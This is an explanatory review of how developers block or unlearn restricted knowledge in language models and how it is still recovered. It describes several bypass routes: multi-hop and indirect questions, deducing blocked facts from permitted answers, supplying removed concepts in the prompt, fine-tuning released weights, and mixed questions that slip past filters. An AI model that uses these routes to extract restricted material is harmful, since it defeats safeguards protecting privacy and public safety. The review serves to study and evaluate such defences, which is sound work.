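# Guardrails and unlearning as defences against disclosure of restricted knowledge, and what multi-hop questions recover

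## Removing knowledge from a model and blocking its disclosure

A large language model is a program that predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its predictions depend on a very large set of numbers called weights, which are adjusted during training until the model predicts a body of text well. In the process, the weights come to encode many facts and skills that no one selected individually. Restricted knowledge is the facts and skills that a developer has decided the model should not disclose, such as private data, copyrighted content or hazardous science.

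A developer can keep restricted knowledge out of a model's weights, or remove it after training, so that the model has nothing to disclose. The developer can also leave the weights alone and block or change answers while people use the model. Blocking is quick and takes few resources, but the knowledge stays in the model, and a question worded in a way the developer did not foresee may still bring it out. Removal would avoid that problem if it worked, but researchers disagree about how often it does.

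### Why developers withhold knowledge

Concern about private data came first, and the law drives much of it. Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, in force since 2018, lets people demand that companies delete their personal data. Machine-learning researchers often read the article as covering trained models as well as the data behind them. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Cooper, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2024) describes that reading as still open to debate. California gives businesses 45 calendar days, extendable to 90, to answer a deletion request, which is little time to retrain a large model. In 2024 Italy's data-protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million, though a court later overturned the decision, as Xu, Du and colleagues recount in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026). Copyright holders have also sued, including several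 newspapers that brought cases against OpenAI and Microsoft over the use of their content.

The fear with hazardous science is misuse. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) warn in *The WMDP Benchmark* that an AI assistant for biology could help someone troubleshoot the development of a biological weapon, and they see similar risks in chemistry and computer security.

What counts as success depends on the motive for removing or blocking the knowledge. Cooper and colleagues observe that a person who never consented to the use of their data may care only that training excluded it, whatever the model later outputs. In a 2019 case about search results, the Court of Justice of the EU required Google to hide certain links from users in member states, but did not necessarily require it to delete the underlying data. For hazardous science, success depends on what a user can get out of the model by any route.

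### Defences that change the weights

Data filtering leaves restricted material out of the training data. This does not guarantee that a model cannot produce such material, because models generalize beyond the documents they learn from. Cooper and colleagues give the example of CommonCanvas, an image generator whose developers used only pictures under Creative Commons licences. It can still draw something very like Mickey Mouse, because the licensed pictures include people's holiday photographs from Disney World. Filtering also cannot remove knowledge from a model that has already been trained.

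Unlearning means changing a trained model's weights to remove chosen knowledge. Researchers split the material into a forget set, which the model should no longer know, and a retain set, which it should still know. The strict standard, exact unlearning, compares the result with a model trained from scratch on everything except the forget set. Because training involves chance (in the order of the examples, for instance), two runs on identical data end with different weights. Unlearning is therefore exact if it produces the same probability distribution over possible weights as retraining without the forget set. Xu and colleagues stress that agreement on a finite list of prompts does not meet this standard, and that a refusal to answer does not show that the knowledge has been removed.

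Since retraining a large model is usually too expensive, most methods only approximate the result. Ordinary training lowers the loss, which is large when the model gives a low probability to the text that actually follows. Gradient ascent, the simplest method, instead raises the loss on the forget set. However, the loss has no upper limit. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) show in *Negative Preference Optimization* that gradient ascent keeps changing the model at about full strength even on items it can no longer produce, and that the whole model soon degenerates into gibberish, which they call catastrophic collapse.

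Negative preference optimization (NPO) modifies gradient ascent by shrinking the update for each item as the model forgets it. Let *r* be the probability the model now gives to a forget-set answer, divided by the probability it gave before unlearning. NPO multiplies the gradient-ascent step for that item by 2*r*ᵝ / (1 + *r*ᵝ), where the developer chooses β. At the start, *r* and the multiplier are both 1, so the two methods take the same step. With β at 1, the multiplier falls to about 0.18 when the answer's probability is a tenth of its original value, and to about 0.02 when it is a hundredth. The model still drifts from its original state, but far more slowly than under gradient ascent, which gives the developer time to stop.

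Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which Li and colleagues introduced for hazardous science, works on the model's interior instead of its answers. A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer hands the next a list of numbers called activations. RMU picks a random direction and keeps it fixed. It then adjusts the weights to minimize a sum of two terms:

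- on hazardous text, the squared distance between the activations at a chosen layer and a large multiple of the random direction;
- on harmless text, the squared distance between the new activations and those of the original model.

When the subject is hazardous, the model's later layers receive something close to noise. On other subjects, they receive roughly the same input as before. The developer only needs to update three layers. The team used Wikipedia articles as the harmless text because they found that text too close to the hazardous subject retaught the model what they were trying to remove.

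It is debatable whether any of these methods removes knowledge. Li and colleagues concede that RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it", because it changes so few layers. Cooper and colleagues class nearly all such fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on a small set of examples) as suppression of outputs, since nothing guarantees that the information has left the weights. Their objection is a good one, because "unlearning" describes what a developer is trying to do to the weights, and whether it happened has to be tested.

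Refusal training lies between removal and blocking. The developer fine-tunes the model to decline harmful requests. This changes the weights, but the aim is to stop the model from answering, whether or not its weights still encode the answer. In 2024, Li and colleagues described refusal training as the main safeguard against malicious use, but said attackers could bypass it with specially built prompts.

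### Defences that act when someone asks

A guardrail blocks or changes a model's answers without changing its weights. The type that needs the fewest resources is a prompt-based guardrail, an instruction or set of examples that the developer places in the prompt before the user's question. When the instruction or examples direct the model to act as if it did not know something, researchers call the method in-context unlearning. Thaker, Maurya and colleagues (2024), in *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs*, used a two-sentence instruction for the Harry Potter books, asking the model to answer "as if you never knew about it". Xu and colleagues describe a variant for classification tasks in which the prompt lists the items to forget with altered labels, alongside items to retain with correct labels.

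A filter is a check separate from the model. An input filter examines the question before the model receives it, and an output filter examines the answer before the user sees it. The check can be a keyword search, a classifier, or a second language model. One of the output filters that Thaker and colleagues built asks a second model whether the answer contains information about anyone on a list. In an example from Cooper and colleagues, a filter has to be able to recognize Spiderman in order to block him, so the system as a whole still holds the information even if the developer has removed it from the main model.

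Guardrails and unlearning both risk collateral loss, meaning they can take away harmless knowledge or abilities along with their target. A filter that blocks every answer containing a person's name also blocks answers about other people with that name. The loss is less visible with unlearning, since a developer may not notice which related facts the model has lost.

### What the questioner can do

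How strong a defence appears depends on who is trying to get past it. The easiest case is an ordinary user who reaches the model only through an interface and asks plain questions about the restricted subject, without engineering prompts or adapting them to earlier answers. Thaker and colleagues call this user "honest but curious". Any of the defences may suffice here, because the user cannot tell a model that lacks a fact from one that successfully hides it. Thaker and colleagues argue that in this setting an effective guardrail is as good as a change to the weights.

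A persistent questioner also works through the interface, but rephrases questions, asks about the subject indirectly and combines several answers. Guardrails are more likely to fail against these tactics. An input filter that searches for a person's name misses a question that describes the person instead. Prompt-based guardrails and refusal training both depend on the model to notice that an innocent-looking question touches the forbidden subject. Data filtering and unlearning should in principle hold up better, because rephrasing a question cannot recover a fact that is absent from the weights. Some providers also let customers fine-tune a model through the interface, which gives them a way to put knowledge back.

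Someone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines, without the developer's prompt and filters. Only data filtering, unlearning and refusal training can still protect the restricted knowledge, and even these may not last, because the holder can train the model further. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, call forgetting "shallow" if small changes to the weights can undo it. In one experiment, they applied three unlearning methods to image classifiers and then tried to recover the lost class by altering the weights slightly. Only one method, fine-tuning, stayed close to the model retrained from scratch. If the developer released the weights before unlearning personal data, the old copies still contain that data, and Thaker and colleagues suggest that unlearning may then be pointless.

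### Facts as a graph, and three routes to a blocked fact

To say precisely what an indirect question is, researchers write each fact as a triple of subject, relation and object. Triples that share entities link up into a knowledge graph, a network in which the entities are points and the relations are the links between them. Five triples about a novel make a small one:

- (The Shining, written by, Stephen King)
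- (Overlook hotel, setting of, The Shining)
- (Jack Torrance, character in, The Shining)
- (Jack Torrance, created by, Stephen King)
- (Stephen King, born in, Maine)

A direct, or single-hop, question names the subject of one fact and asks for its object, as in "Who wrote *The Shining*?" A multi-hop question requires two or more linked facts. In the usual construction, which Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023) set out in *MQuAKE*, the object of each fact is the subject of the next, and the question names only the first subject.

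Suppose a developer has blocked a model from disclosing that Stephen King wrote *The Shining*, and the model now declines the direct question. An indirect question may still reveal the fact. If a user asks who wrote the novel set in the Overlook hotel, the model can identify the book from the hotel and then King from the book, even though the question doesn't name the book.

A model may also use the blocked fact as an unstated intermediate step. If someone asks in which state the author of *The Shining* was born, the correct answer is Maine. Neither the question nor the answer mentions King, so a filter that looks for his name doesn't block the answer, even though the model has apparently used the blocked fact to reach it.

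The remaining way to recover a restricted fact is to deduce it from other facts. A model that won't say who wrote *The Shining* may still say that Jack Torrance is a character in it and, in reply to a separate question, that Stephen King created Jack Torrance. Anyone can then infer that King wrote *The Shining*. A target fact's supporting subgraph is the set of facts around it that the model still affirms and from which someone might infer it.

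Deduction complicates removal as well as blocking, because the blocked fact need not be in the weights. A model retrained without any sentence naming the author of *The Shining* could still supply both premises needed to deduce the author. That model fully meets the standard of exact unlearning, yet the fact is still available. Cooper and colleagues describe a more serious case, in which a developer retrains a model without one person's records but keeps the records of similar people. A user who enters that person's address and demographic details might then obtain a correct inference about their health.

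### The test sets

Experiments on these defences repeatedly use five public test sets. Eldan and Russinovich (2023) introduced the earliest one for unlearning in *Who's Harry Potter?*, where they fine-tuned a model to replace its knowledge of the books with generic text. Afterwards it gave Harry's two best friends as "a talking cat and a dragon". The test has 300 questions about the series, and a judge model (a language model that scores another model's answers) rates each answer from 0 to 5 for familiarity with the books.

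*TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) tests unlearning on invented authors rather than famous books. The researchers had GPT-4 invent 200 authors with 20 questions and answers each, fine-tuned a model on all of them, and set the task of forgetting 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. Because these authors appear only in the dataset, researchers can train a comparison model on data that excludes the authors to be forgotten, which is hardly possible with real pretraining data. WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) consists of 3,668 four-choice questions on biology, computer security and chemistry. Its questions cover precursors and components of dangerous knowledge, since publishing the dangerous knowledge itself would defeat the purpose.

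*RWKU* (2024) tests unlearning on 200 famous people, with 13,131 probes of the knowledge to forget and 11,379 probes of neighbouring knowledge to keep. More than half of the forget probes are adversarial, and the rest are fill-in-the-blank items and plain questions. Choosing celebrities guarantees that models already know the material. Maini and colleagues would object that celebrities are the people least likely to need forgetting, and that most deletion requests will come from private individuals who appear in a handful of documents. Both points are fair, and a method that works on an invented author with 20 facts may well fail on someone described by thousands of web pages.

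*MQuAKE* supplies the multi-hop questions, which Zhong and colleagues built from chains of two, three and four facts in Wikidata, a public database of triples. One example is where the employer of WALL-E's creator has its headquarters (Andrew Stanton, then Pixar, then Emeryville). They kept only chains whose individual facts their main test model, GPT-J, could already recall, so that a wrong answer would not simply mean the model lacked a fact. They designed the set for knowledge editing, in which a developer replaces one fact with another and the model passes if it gives the answer that follows from the new fact. After unlearning there is no new answer to give, so researchers who borrow these questions have to decide what counts as a good response.

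## Theory: what hiding a fact requires when other facts imply it

Database researchers were studying how users can deduce secrets from permitted answers long before anyone tried unlearning in language models. A hospital database might answer only harmless questions and still let a user work out a diagnosis that the administrator wants to protect. Research on preventing this is called controlled query evaluation. Biskup and Weibert, in *Confidentiality Policies for Controlled Query Evaluation*, trace it to a 1983 paper by Sicherman, de Jonge and van de Riet and to later work by Bonatti and others. A database holds an explicit list of facts, and logic determines what follows from them, so researchers can prove whether a secret is safe. Nobody can do this for a large language model, but the database results show what a complete defence would have to achieve.

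### Closure, and a small example

In controlled query evaluation, the administrator writes a policy listing the sentences a user must not be able to infer. The system keeps a log of what it assumes the user knew at the start and every answer it has given since. Before each new answer, a program called a censor checks whether the log and the answer together would imply a sentence in the policy. If they would, the censor either refuses to answer or gives a false answer, which researchers call lying.

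The check relies on the closure of a set of facts, meaning everything that follows from them under fixed rules. To compute a closure, one applies every rule to the facts, adds the results to the set, and repeats until nothing new appears. If *L* is the log and Cl(*L*) its closure, a secret is safe only while it is outside Cl(*L*).

Three of the earlier facts about *The Shining* are enough for an example:

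- *A*: Jack Torrance is a character in *The Shining*.
- *B*: Stephen King created Jack Torrance.
- *S*: Stephen King wrote *The Shining*.

The only rule is that whoever created a character in a novel wrote the novel. The user knows the rule, and *S* is the secret. Refusing to confirm *S* is not enough to hide it, because a user who asks about *A* and *B* gets true answers and can infer *S* from them: Cl({*A*, *B*}) = {*A*, *B*, *S*}. The censor must therefore also withhold *A* or *B*. It can safely give the other, since neither implies *S* alone.

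Logic alone does not determine whether to withhold *A* or *B*. In *Enhancing cooperativity in controlled query evaluation over ontologies*, Bonatti, Cima and colleagues (2025) base the choice on the order of the questions. Their system answers truthfully for as long as it can, on the grounds that users probably ask first about what matters most to them. *Controlled Query Evaluation through Epistemic Dependencies* (2024) analyses a more cautious method, which gives only the answers that every optimal censor would give. An optimal censor protects the secrets while answering as much as possible. In the example, one optimal censor withholds *A* and another withholds *B*, so the cautious method withholds both. Bonatti and colleagues show that even this method does not always guarantee confidentiality.

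### Refusing and lying

A refusal can give away the secret. Suppose the system has confirmed *A*, and the user asks whether King created Jack Torrance. Only a "yes" would imply the secret. If the censor refuses only when the true answer is "yes", a user who knows this can deduce *S* from the refusal. Biskup and Weibert, in *Refusal in Incomplete Databases*, call this a meta inference. They assume that the user knows both the policy and the censor's algorithm. This assumption is strict but reasonable, because an attacker may be an insider and people can often guess what an organisation wants to hide.

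The remedy is to make refusals independent of the truth. *Selected Results and Related Issues of Confidentiality-Preserving Controlled Interaction Execution* (Biskup, 2016) sets out a rule under which the censor tests both possible answers and refuses if either would imply a secret, unless the user can already deduce the true answer. This makes the system less helpful. If a job applicant's cancer is a secret, the system must also refuse to say that a healthy applicant does not have cancer, since otherwise every refusal would reveal that the applicant has it. An online essay, *Glomarization FAQ*, gives an everyday example of the same problem, in which someone truthfully denies a series of crimes to the police and declines to comment on just one.

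Lying avoids that giveaway, as long as each lie is consistent with all the other answers. The table shows how three censors respond to the same questions about *The Shining*.

| Question | Refuses only the secret | Refuses if either answer would imply the secret | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is *A* true? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Is *B* true? | Yes | Refusal | No |
| Is *S* true? | Refusal | Refusal | No |
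| What the user can conclude about *S* | It is true | Nothing | It is false, if the user trusts the answers |

Sometimes no safe lie exists. If a user already knows that a patient has either cancer or AIDS, and both diagnoses are secret, then answering "yes" to a question about cancer discloses one and answering "no" discloses the other. Biskup and Weibert (2005), in *Keeping Secrets in Incomplete Databases*, call this a "hopeless situation". A censor that only lies has to avoid it by never letting the user learn that at least one of the secrets is true. A combined censor lies when it safely can and refuses otherwise. A censor that only refuses gives no false answers, which matters to a doctor choosing a drug.

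Language models both refuse and lie in this sense. Refusal training produces open refusals. A prompt-based guardrail that instructs a model to answer as if it had never known a fact requires it to lie by saying "I don't know". The lie must be consistent with the model's answers to every related question. A model that says it doesn't know who wrote *The Shining* but gives Maine as the author's birthplace has contradicted itself.

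When a database is incomplete, "I don't know" is sometimes the true answer, but it can also leak information. Biskup and Weibert point out that a user may be able to work out that the database would lack a certain fact only if the secret were true. Their refusal censor for incomplete databases therefore needs three extra conditions for refusing, and they prove that no safe censor of this type can use fewer.

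### The standard of secrecy and its cost

The formal standard is that the user must never be able to conclude with certainty that the secret is true. For every database, every secret in the policy and every series of questions, there must be another possible database that produces the same answers but in which the secret is false or missing. The censor in the middle column of the table meets this standard because it would give the same replies, one "yes" and two refusals, if *A* were true and both *B* and *S* were false.

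Exact unlearning is a weaker standard because a model retrained without the forget set may still supply *A* and *B*, whereas the alternative database must neither state nor imply the secret.

Full secrecy is hard to achieve even for databases. The log has to cover everything the user has learned. Because users can share answers, Bonatti and colleagues treat several users as one person who asked all their questions. *Controlled Query Evaluation for Datalog and OWL 2 Profile Ontologies* (2015) proves that, for rules in the logic language Datalog, no algorithm can always decide whether an optimal censor of one common type exists.

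A language model's developer is worse off, because they have no complete list of the facts in the weights, no fixed set of rules and little idea of what each user already knows. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) shows that a model's individually harmless answers can together add up to a restricted answer, and proves that any defence which limits this leakage also makes the model less useful.

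### Recovery and inference

Suppose a developer makes a model unlearn *S*, but the model still names King when asked who wrote the novel set in the Overlook Hotel. One explanation is recovery, meaning that *S* was still in the weights and the indirect question brought it out. The other is inference, meaning that *S* is gone and the model worked out the author from facts that remain, such as *A* and *B*.

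Recovering *S* from the weights shows that removal failed, but inferring it from other facts does not. Both count as disclosure, because the user gets the restricted fact either way. The distinction therefore matters little for a guardrail, which only has to prevent disclosure. It matters a great deal for unlearning, because the developer needs a better method if *S* remained in the weights and a longer forget set if the model inferred it. Some researchers call for the longer forget set under the name deep unlearning, which also removes enough neighbouring facts to block the deduction.

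A wrong or missing answer is also hard to interpret, because language models apply rules less reliably than a theorem prover does. A model may affirm *A* and *B* but fail to produce *S*, and the user can then deduce *S* without the model's help.

Researchers can best separate the two explanations by putting the same question to a model that never trained on *S*. If that model names King just as often, inference is enough to explain the answer. They can run this comparison with *TOFU*'s invented authors, but hardly with a famous novel. For real-world facts, then, a correct answer to a multi-hop question is good evidence of disclosure but much weaker evidence that unlearning left the fact in the weights.

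### Knowledge that returns through the prompt

Users can also supply missing knowledge themselves. Language models can learn a new task or concept from a description in the prompt, an ability called in-context learning. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) argue in *UnUnlearning* that this ability undermines unlearning as a way to stop a model from doing something harmful. They use "ununlearning" for any case in which a prompt supplies knowledge that a developer removed or that the model never learned.

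"UnUnlearning" divides knowledge into axioms, which are its smallest units, and theorems, which the model can build from them. Its example has six axioms: ear, eye, tail, big, striped and gallops. An animal with ears, eyes and a tail is a cat, a big striped cat is a tiger, and something big and striped that gallops is a zebra. If a developer forbids all reasoning about tigers and makes the model unlearn the concept perfectly, the axioms remain, because the model needs them for cats and zebras. A user who describes a tiger in those terms gives the model enough to reason about tigers again. Removing "big" and "striped" as well would prevent this, but the model could then no longer reason about zebras either.

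If *K* is what the model retains and *P* is what the user puts in the prompt, the restricted knowledge must stay outside their combined closure, Cl(*K* ∪ *P*), for every prompt a user might write. Unlearning reduces *K* but does not control *P*. Shumailov and colleagues stress that this limit applies even to exact unlearning. No method can remove a concept more thoroughly than never training on it, yet a model that never trained on tigers can still reason about them once someone explains what they are.

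They conclude that developers will still need to filter content for as long as the model is in use, to catch attempts to reintroduce the removed knowledge. They do not expect filters to be reliable either, partly because whether a question is harmful can depend on its context. Teaching the model that a subject is off limits also has a drawback familiar from database research. A malicious user may infer from the model's refusal to give a particular chemical recipe that the recipe is worth pursuing.

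The paper argues from examples rather than experiments, and the strength of its argument depends on the type of knowledge. If a user has to tell the model that King wrote *The Shining* before it will say so, the model has disclosed nothing. The same goes for a private phone number or any other arbitrary fact that the remaining facts do not imply. The argument is much stronger for technical skills, where a short description from the user might let the model contribute a lot of reasoning. Shumailov and colleagues accordingly consider only developers who want to prevent a harmful use, and set aside unlearning for privacy.

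### Removal and suppression as different aims

Cooper and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by looking at the training data. They distinguish observed information, which appears in the data, from latent information, which a model can derive from patterns in it. Suppose the data include the fact that Carlos is going to a party at Susan's house on Thursday and, somewhere else, the fact that Susan lives in Philadelphia. A model might conclude that Carlos will be in Philadelphia on Thursday, although this appears in no document. The conclusion could be false, since Carlos might join by video call. Controlled query evaluation deals with what strictly follows from the facts, but language models also make plausible guesses, and Cooper and colleagues note that even a wrong guess about someone's health can violate their privacy.

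Retraining without certain documents removes only observed information. To keep a model from producing latent information, a developer would have to decide which documents contribute to it, and there may be no sensible cutoff. Cooper and colleagues point out that a high-school chemistry course contains enough to derive the formulas of some toxic molecules. If a developer deleted only the documents that name those molecules, the model could still derive the formulas, but deleting school chemistry too would ruin the model for many legitimate users.

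Suppression cannot replace removal either. If a law requires a company to delete someone's records from its training data, an output filter probably won't satisfy it, however well it works. But Cooper and colleagues suspect that people often care mainly about what the model outputs, and that research aimed at policy should concentrate on suppression.

The distinction also affects how to read test results. Researchers usually evaluate unlearning by prompting the model, which measures its outputs and gives little direct information about its weights. Cooper and colleagues add that the multiple-choice format of WMDP does not let users reintroduce removed information through the prompt. A low score after unlearning shows that the model does badly on those questions as written, but not how it would do with a user who supplies some of the missing background.

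### The case for unlearning anyway

These arguments rule out a guarantee, but a developer may settle for making disclosure harder. A user who wants to restore a removed concept through the prompt has to know what is missing, describe it accurately and judge whether the model's reasoning is sound. An expert might manage this, but in biology and chemistry the people developers worry about most are often novices whom a model could bring closer to expert level. Shumailov and colleagues accept that unlearning can be an effective control on what a model learns in training, and Cooper and colleagues allow that removing data may make similar outputs less likely.

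The case for removing knowledge from the model itself is stronger once a developer releases the weights, because the filtering that Shumailov and colleagues recommend has to run in a system around the model. Cooper and colleagues observe that everyone who builds on an open-weight model would have to add such guardrails themselves, and that a malicious user has no reason to do so. Even imperfect removal may then be worth having.

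The protection this gives depends on what remains in the model. Unlearning who wrote *The Shining* gives almost no protection if a questioner can still get *A* and *B* from the model, because the answer follows from them in one step. Unlearning protects a fact far better if the questioner can recover it only through a long chain of technical reasoning that they cannot check.

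## Experiments with direct questions

The simplest way to test a defence is to ask the model for the restricted fact. In *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs*, Thaker and colleagues did this with three public test sets, comparing prompts and filters with methods that change the weights. They assumed the honest but curious user described earlier, who asks plain questions and does not adapt them to the model's answers. Their results therefore show how guardrails hold up against that user, but not what a more determined user could get.

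### A prompt for Harry Potter

Thaker and colleagues put their two-sentence instruction before each of the 300 Harry Potter questions, and GPT-4 scored the answers for familiarity with the books. The instruction halved the score of Llama-2-7B, a small open-weight model from Meta. Twenty steps of Eldan and Russinovich's fine-tuning lowered it further. Llama-2-13B, a larger model, scored lower with the instruction than the fine-tuned 7B model did, and GPT-4 with the instruction scored lowest of all. Thaker and colleagues admit that comparing different models in this way is not quite fair, but it makes sense that a prompt-based guardrail improves as models get better at following instructions.

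The instruction also lowered scores on some unrelated tests. HellaSwag is a common-sense test in which a model picks the most likely of four endings to a passage. Llama-2-7B's accuracy on it fell from 0.577 to 0.189 with the instruction, but only to 0.557 with fine-tuning. Accuracy on easy school science questions fell from 0.744 to 0.639 with the instruction, while two other tests barely changed. The HellaSwag score is below the 0.25 expected from guessing, so the instruction probably disrupted how the model handled the test's format, rather than just making it less capable.

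Some of the denials were unconvincing. When a question described a potion that gives the drinker someone else's appearance, Llama-2-7B replied that it wasn't sure it had heard of such a thing, and then named Polyjuice Potion. GPT-4 usually answered that it had no information. But when one item described an owl bringing a boy an invitation to a school, without naming the books, GPT-4 completed the sentence with "magic and wizardry" before declining to continue.

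### Filters for invented authors

On *TOFU*, the set of invented authors, a one-line instruction did not change the model's answers, perhaps because the model had memorized most of them word for word. Thaker and colleagues therefore tried four output filters, each of which replaced an answer with a refusal if it seemed to concern an author on the forget list. Each cell of the table gives the share of forget questions blocked, then the share of retain questions answered correctly.

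| Output filter | 2 authors to forget | 10 authors | 20 authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, asked whether a listed name is involved | 95% / 99.8% | 97.5% / 99.6% | 92.2% / 99.5% |
| Keyword search for the names | 100% / 100% | 94% / 100% | 92% / 100% |
| Classifier trained on the *TOFU* data | 97% / 99% | 99% / 99% | 97% / 93% |
| Llama-2-7B, asked the same as GPT-4 | 82.5% / 75.3% | 99.5% / 9.9% | 92.5% / 21.2% |

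Keyword search does so well because almost every *TOFU* question concerns exactly one author, whose full name appears in the question or the answer. When the team later searched both the question and the answer, the filter blocked all the forget questions in the 2- and 10-author sets and 99.7% in the 20-author set. The one question it missed used only a surname. Few real requests would identify a single subject so clearly. GPT-4 also had an advantage because it had written the authors' biographies.

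The last row shows why the share of blocked questions means little by itself. With ten names on its list, Llama-2-7B blocked nearly every forget question, but also about nine in ten of the answers it should have let through.

### Hazardous science

WMDP required a different approach because its questions are multiple choice, and an output filter cannot detect restricted knowledge from a single letter. The prompt-based guardrail was one sentence: "If the query can be used to create a weapon, answer incorrectly." The input filter used Llama-2-7B to classify whether a question on biology or computing would suit a general college exam. If not, the main model received an instruction to give a random wrong answer. The table gives accuracy in percent. The general knowledge and virology scores come from MMLU, a broad test of academic subjects.

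| Defence | Biology | Computer security | Chemistry | General knowledge | Virology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.7 | 44.0 | 45.8 | 58.1 | 52.4 |
| RMU | 31.2 | 28.2 | 45.8 | 57.1 | 25.9 |
| Prompt | 48.7 | 39.8 | 39.0 | 46.1 | 41.6 |
| Input filter | 47.5 | 37.4 | 35.3 | 56.6 | 48.2 |
| Trained classifier | 31.7 | 39.8 | 34.8 | 54.1 | 49.4 |

Random guessing would score about 25 on each subject. RMU lowered the model's score on hazardous biology nearly to that level, while the prompt and the simple filter removed less than half of the model's advantage over guessing. But RMU also lowered the score on ordinary virology to the level of guessing, while the filter barely changed it.

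Li and colleagues unlearned only biology and computer security, because they doubted that the safety benefit of removing chemistry would outweigh the damage to the model's general abilities. In the chemistry column, RMU left the score at 45.8 and the filter cut it to 35.3. The filter therefore had some effect on chemistry, but these scores cannot be used to compare it with unlearning.

The trained classifier almost matched RMU on biology while sparing virology, but Thaker and colleagues had to train it on half of the test questions and measure it on the other half to get this result. When they trained it on the scientific articles that come with WMDP, it did no better than chance. A developer would therefore need a good sample of the questions users will ask.

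Instructing a model to answer incorrectly also creates the problem that database censors face, where a predictable response reveals what it was meant to hide. A model that always recognized the right answer and avoided it would score zero, and a user who noticed could rule out whichever option it chose. To appear ignorant, the model has to be right about a quarter of the time, as it would be by guessing among four options.

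### Equal scores for hiding and removal

Fine-tuning did better than guardrails on some of these tests and worse on others. None of the guardrails removed anything from the weights, yet some scored as well as methods meant to do so. A test of the model's outputs alone therefore cannot show that knowledge has been removed. Thaker and colleagues concluded that researchers should try a guardrail that needs little compute before crediting a method that needs much more, and that the field needs measurements that can distinguish the two.

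*Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) describes a guardrail that compares each question with stored patterns derived from the forget set and, when it finds a match, rotates the model's activations away from the forbidden material. With two *TOFU* authors to forget, its outputs were closer than those of any other method tested to the outputs of a model never trained on those authors, but deleting the stored patterns restores the original model.

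Unlearning can leave a similar gap. In *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally* (2025), researchers applied gradient ascent to models of several sizes and tested facts about people as both questions and biographies. Larger models suppressed answers to the questions better but retained more of the same facts in the biographies. Testing with questions alone would therefore make unlearning appear more effective in larger models.

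### Questions that mix forget and retain

Most tests ask about forbidden and permitted material separately, although a real question may involve both. In *Position*, Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024) surveyed 72 unlearning papers from 2024 and found that 82% used separate questions. They argue that this design rewards a method for telling the two kinds of question apart, which is much easier than forgetting.

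One experiment combined pairs of *TOFU* questions, one about an author to forget and one about an author to keep. One combined question asked for the names of two authors, given their birthplaces and dates of birth. A model retrained without data on the author to forget got that author's name wrong and the other's right, as it should. A model fine-tuned to decline questions about forgotten authors declined the whole request. ECO, a guardrail that uses a classifier to detect forbidden questions and scrambles them before the model processes them, classified the combined question as harmless, and the model named both authors.

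Across the full set of pairs, the fine-tuned model and ECO both answered the permitted half much worse than when they received it alone. With gradient ascent, a cruder method, the quality of the answers hardly changed, although it was lower to begin with. The weakness therefore affects any method that in effect decides whether to answer a question as a whole, not only guardrails.

The team also changed harmless multiple-choice questions by replacing one wrong option with "SARS-CoV-2", a term common in the material that RMU unlearns. The original model generally did slightly better on the changed questions, but the unlearned model's accuracy dropped almost to chance. RMU disrupts the activations at one chosen layer when the text looks hazardous, and a single term seems to have been enough to trigger this.

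A follow-up, *BLUR* (Hu, Kale and colleagues, 2025), extended both tests and scored answers by how much of the original model's wording survived. With gradient ascent, the score for the permitted half of a pair fell from 0.31 to 0.14 on Harry Potter and from 0.25 to 0.09 on *RWKU*, the set of famous people. Some of this drop may come from having to answer two questions at once, because the score compares each reply with the original model's reply to the permitted question alone. Inserting forbidden terms into wrong options again hurt RMU but did little harm to gradient ascent or NPO, so that fault is specific to RMU and perhaps methods like it.

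Separating hazardous from harmless questions in a test can also let a method pass by accident. Thaker and colleagues found that an early version of ECO's classifier perfectly distinguished WMDP's hazardous questions from harmless ones by relying on the word "college", which the testing software placed in the headings of many harmless questions. Without the headings, the classifier was right only 37% of the time, worse than a coin toss.

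### Longer forget lists

Most developers will have to protect more than a handful of items, and requests keep arriving. The Llama-2-7B filter performed poorly with a longer list, although Thaker and colleagues could not tell whether the cause was the number of names or the particular names. A guardrail that lists its targets in the prompt also becomes slower and more expensive to run as the list grows, and the prompt may eventually exceed the length the model can process.

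Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, trained Llama-3.2-3B on all the *TOFU* authors, then used it to compare two prompt-based guardrails with four unlearning methods. The first guardrail, ICUL, shows the model some retain questions with correct answers and the forget question with a wrong one. The second, SPUL, precedes the question with a learned set of numbers that affects the model as a prompt would but contains no words. The unlearning methods were RMU, NPO and two variants of NPO, SimNPO and AltPO.

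The main measure was forget quality, which Maini and colleagues introduced with *TOFU*. For each forget question, a program computes the ratio between the probabilities the model gives to false answers and the probability it gives to a true one. A statistical test then compares these ratios with those of a model that never trained on the forgotten authors. Forget quality is the test's p-value, so a score near 1 means little or no evidence of a difference between the two models, and a score near 0 means strong evidence of one.

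| Method | 2 authors (40 questions) | 10 authors (200 questions) | 20 authors (400 questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.919 | 0.965 | 0.942 |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 0.924 | 0.984 |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 0.988 | 0.994 |
| RMU | 0.765 | 0.466 | 0.581 |
| SPUL | 0.266 | 0.006 | 0.001 |
| ICUL | 0.405 | 0.088 | 0.006 |

The prompt-based methods lost nearly all their forget quality as the list grew, while NPO and its variants stayed above 0.9. Gupta and colleagues point out that the scores used by the methods' developers would have hidden this loss. SPUL's forget accuracy, for example, fell only from 64.1% to 59.5%.

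Most of the fall comes from the larger sample, which made an existing difference easier to detect, so it does not mean that the guardrails became worse. The p-value in the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test depends on the number of questions as well as on the difference between the models. When it is small, it is roughly 2*e*^(−*nD*²), where *D* is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions and *n* is the number of questions. A gap of 0.22 gives a p-value of about 0.3 with 40 questions and less than one in ten million with 400. The published scores imply that SPUL's gap shrank from about 0.22 to 0.14, and ICUL's from about 0.20 to 0.12.

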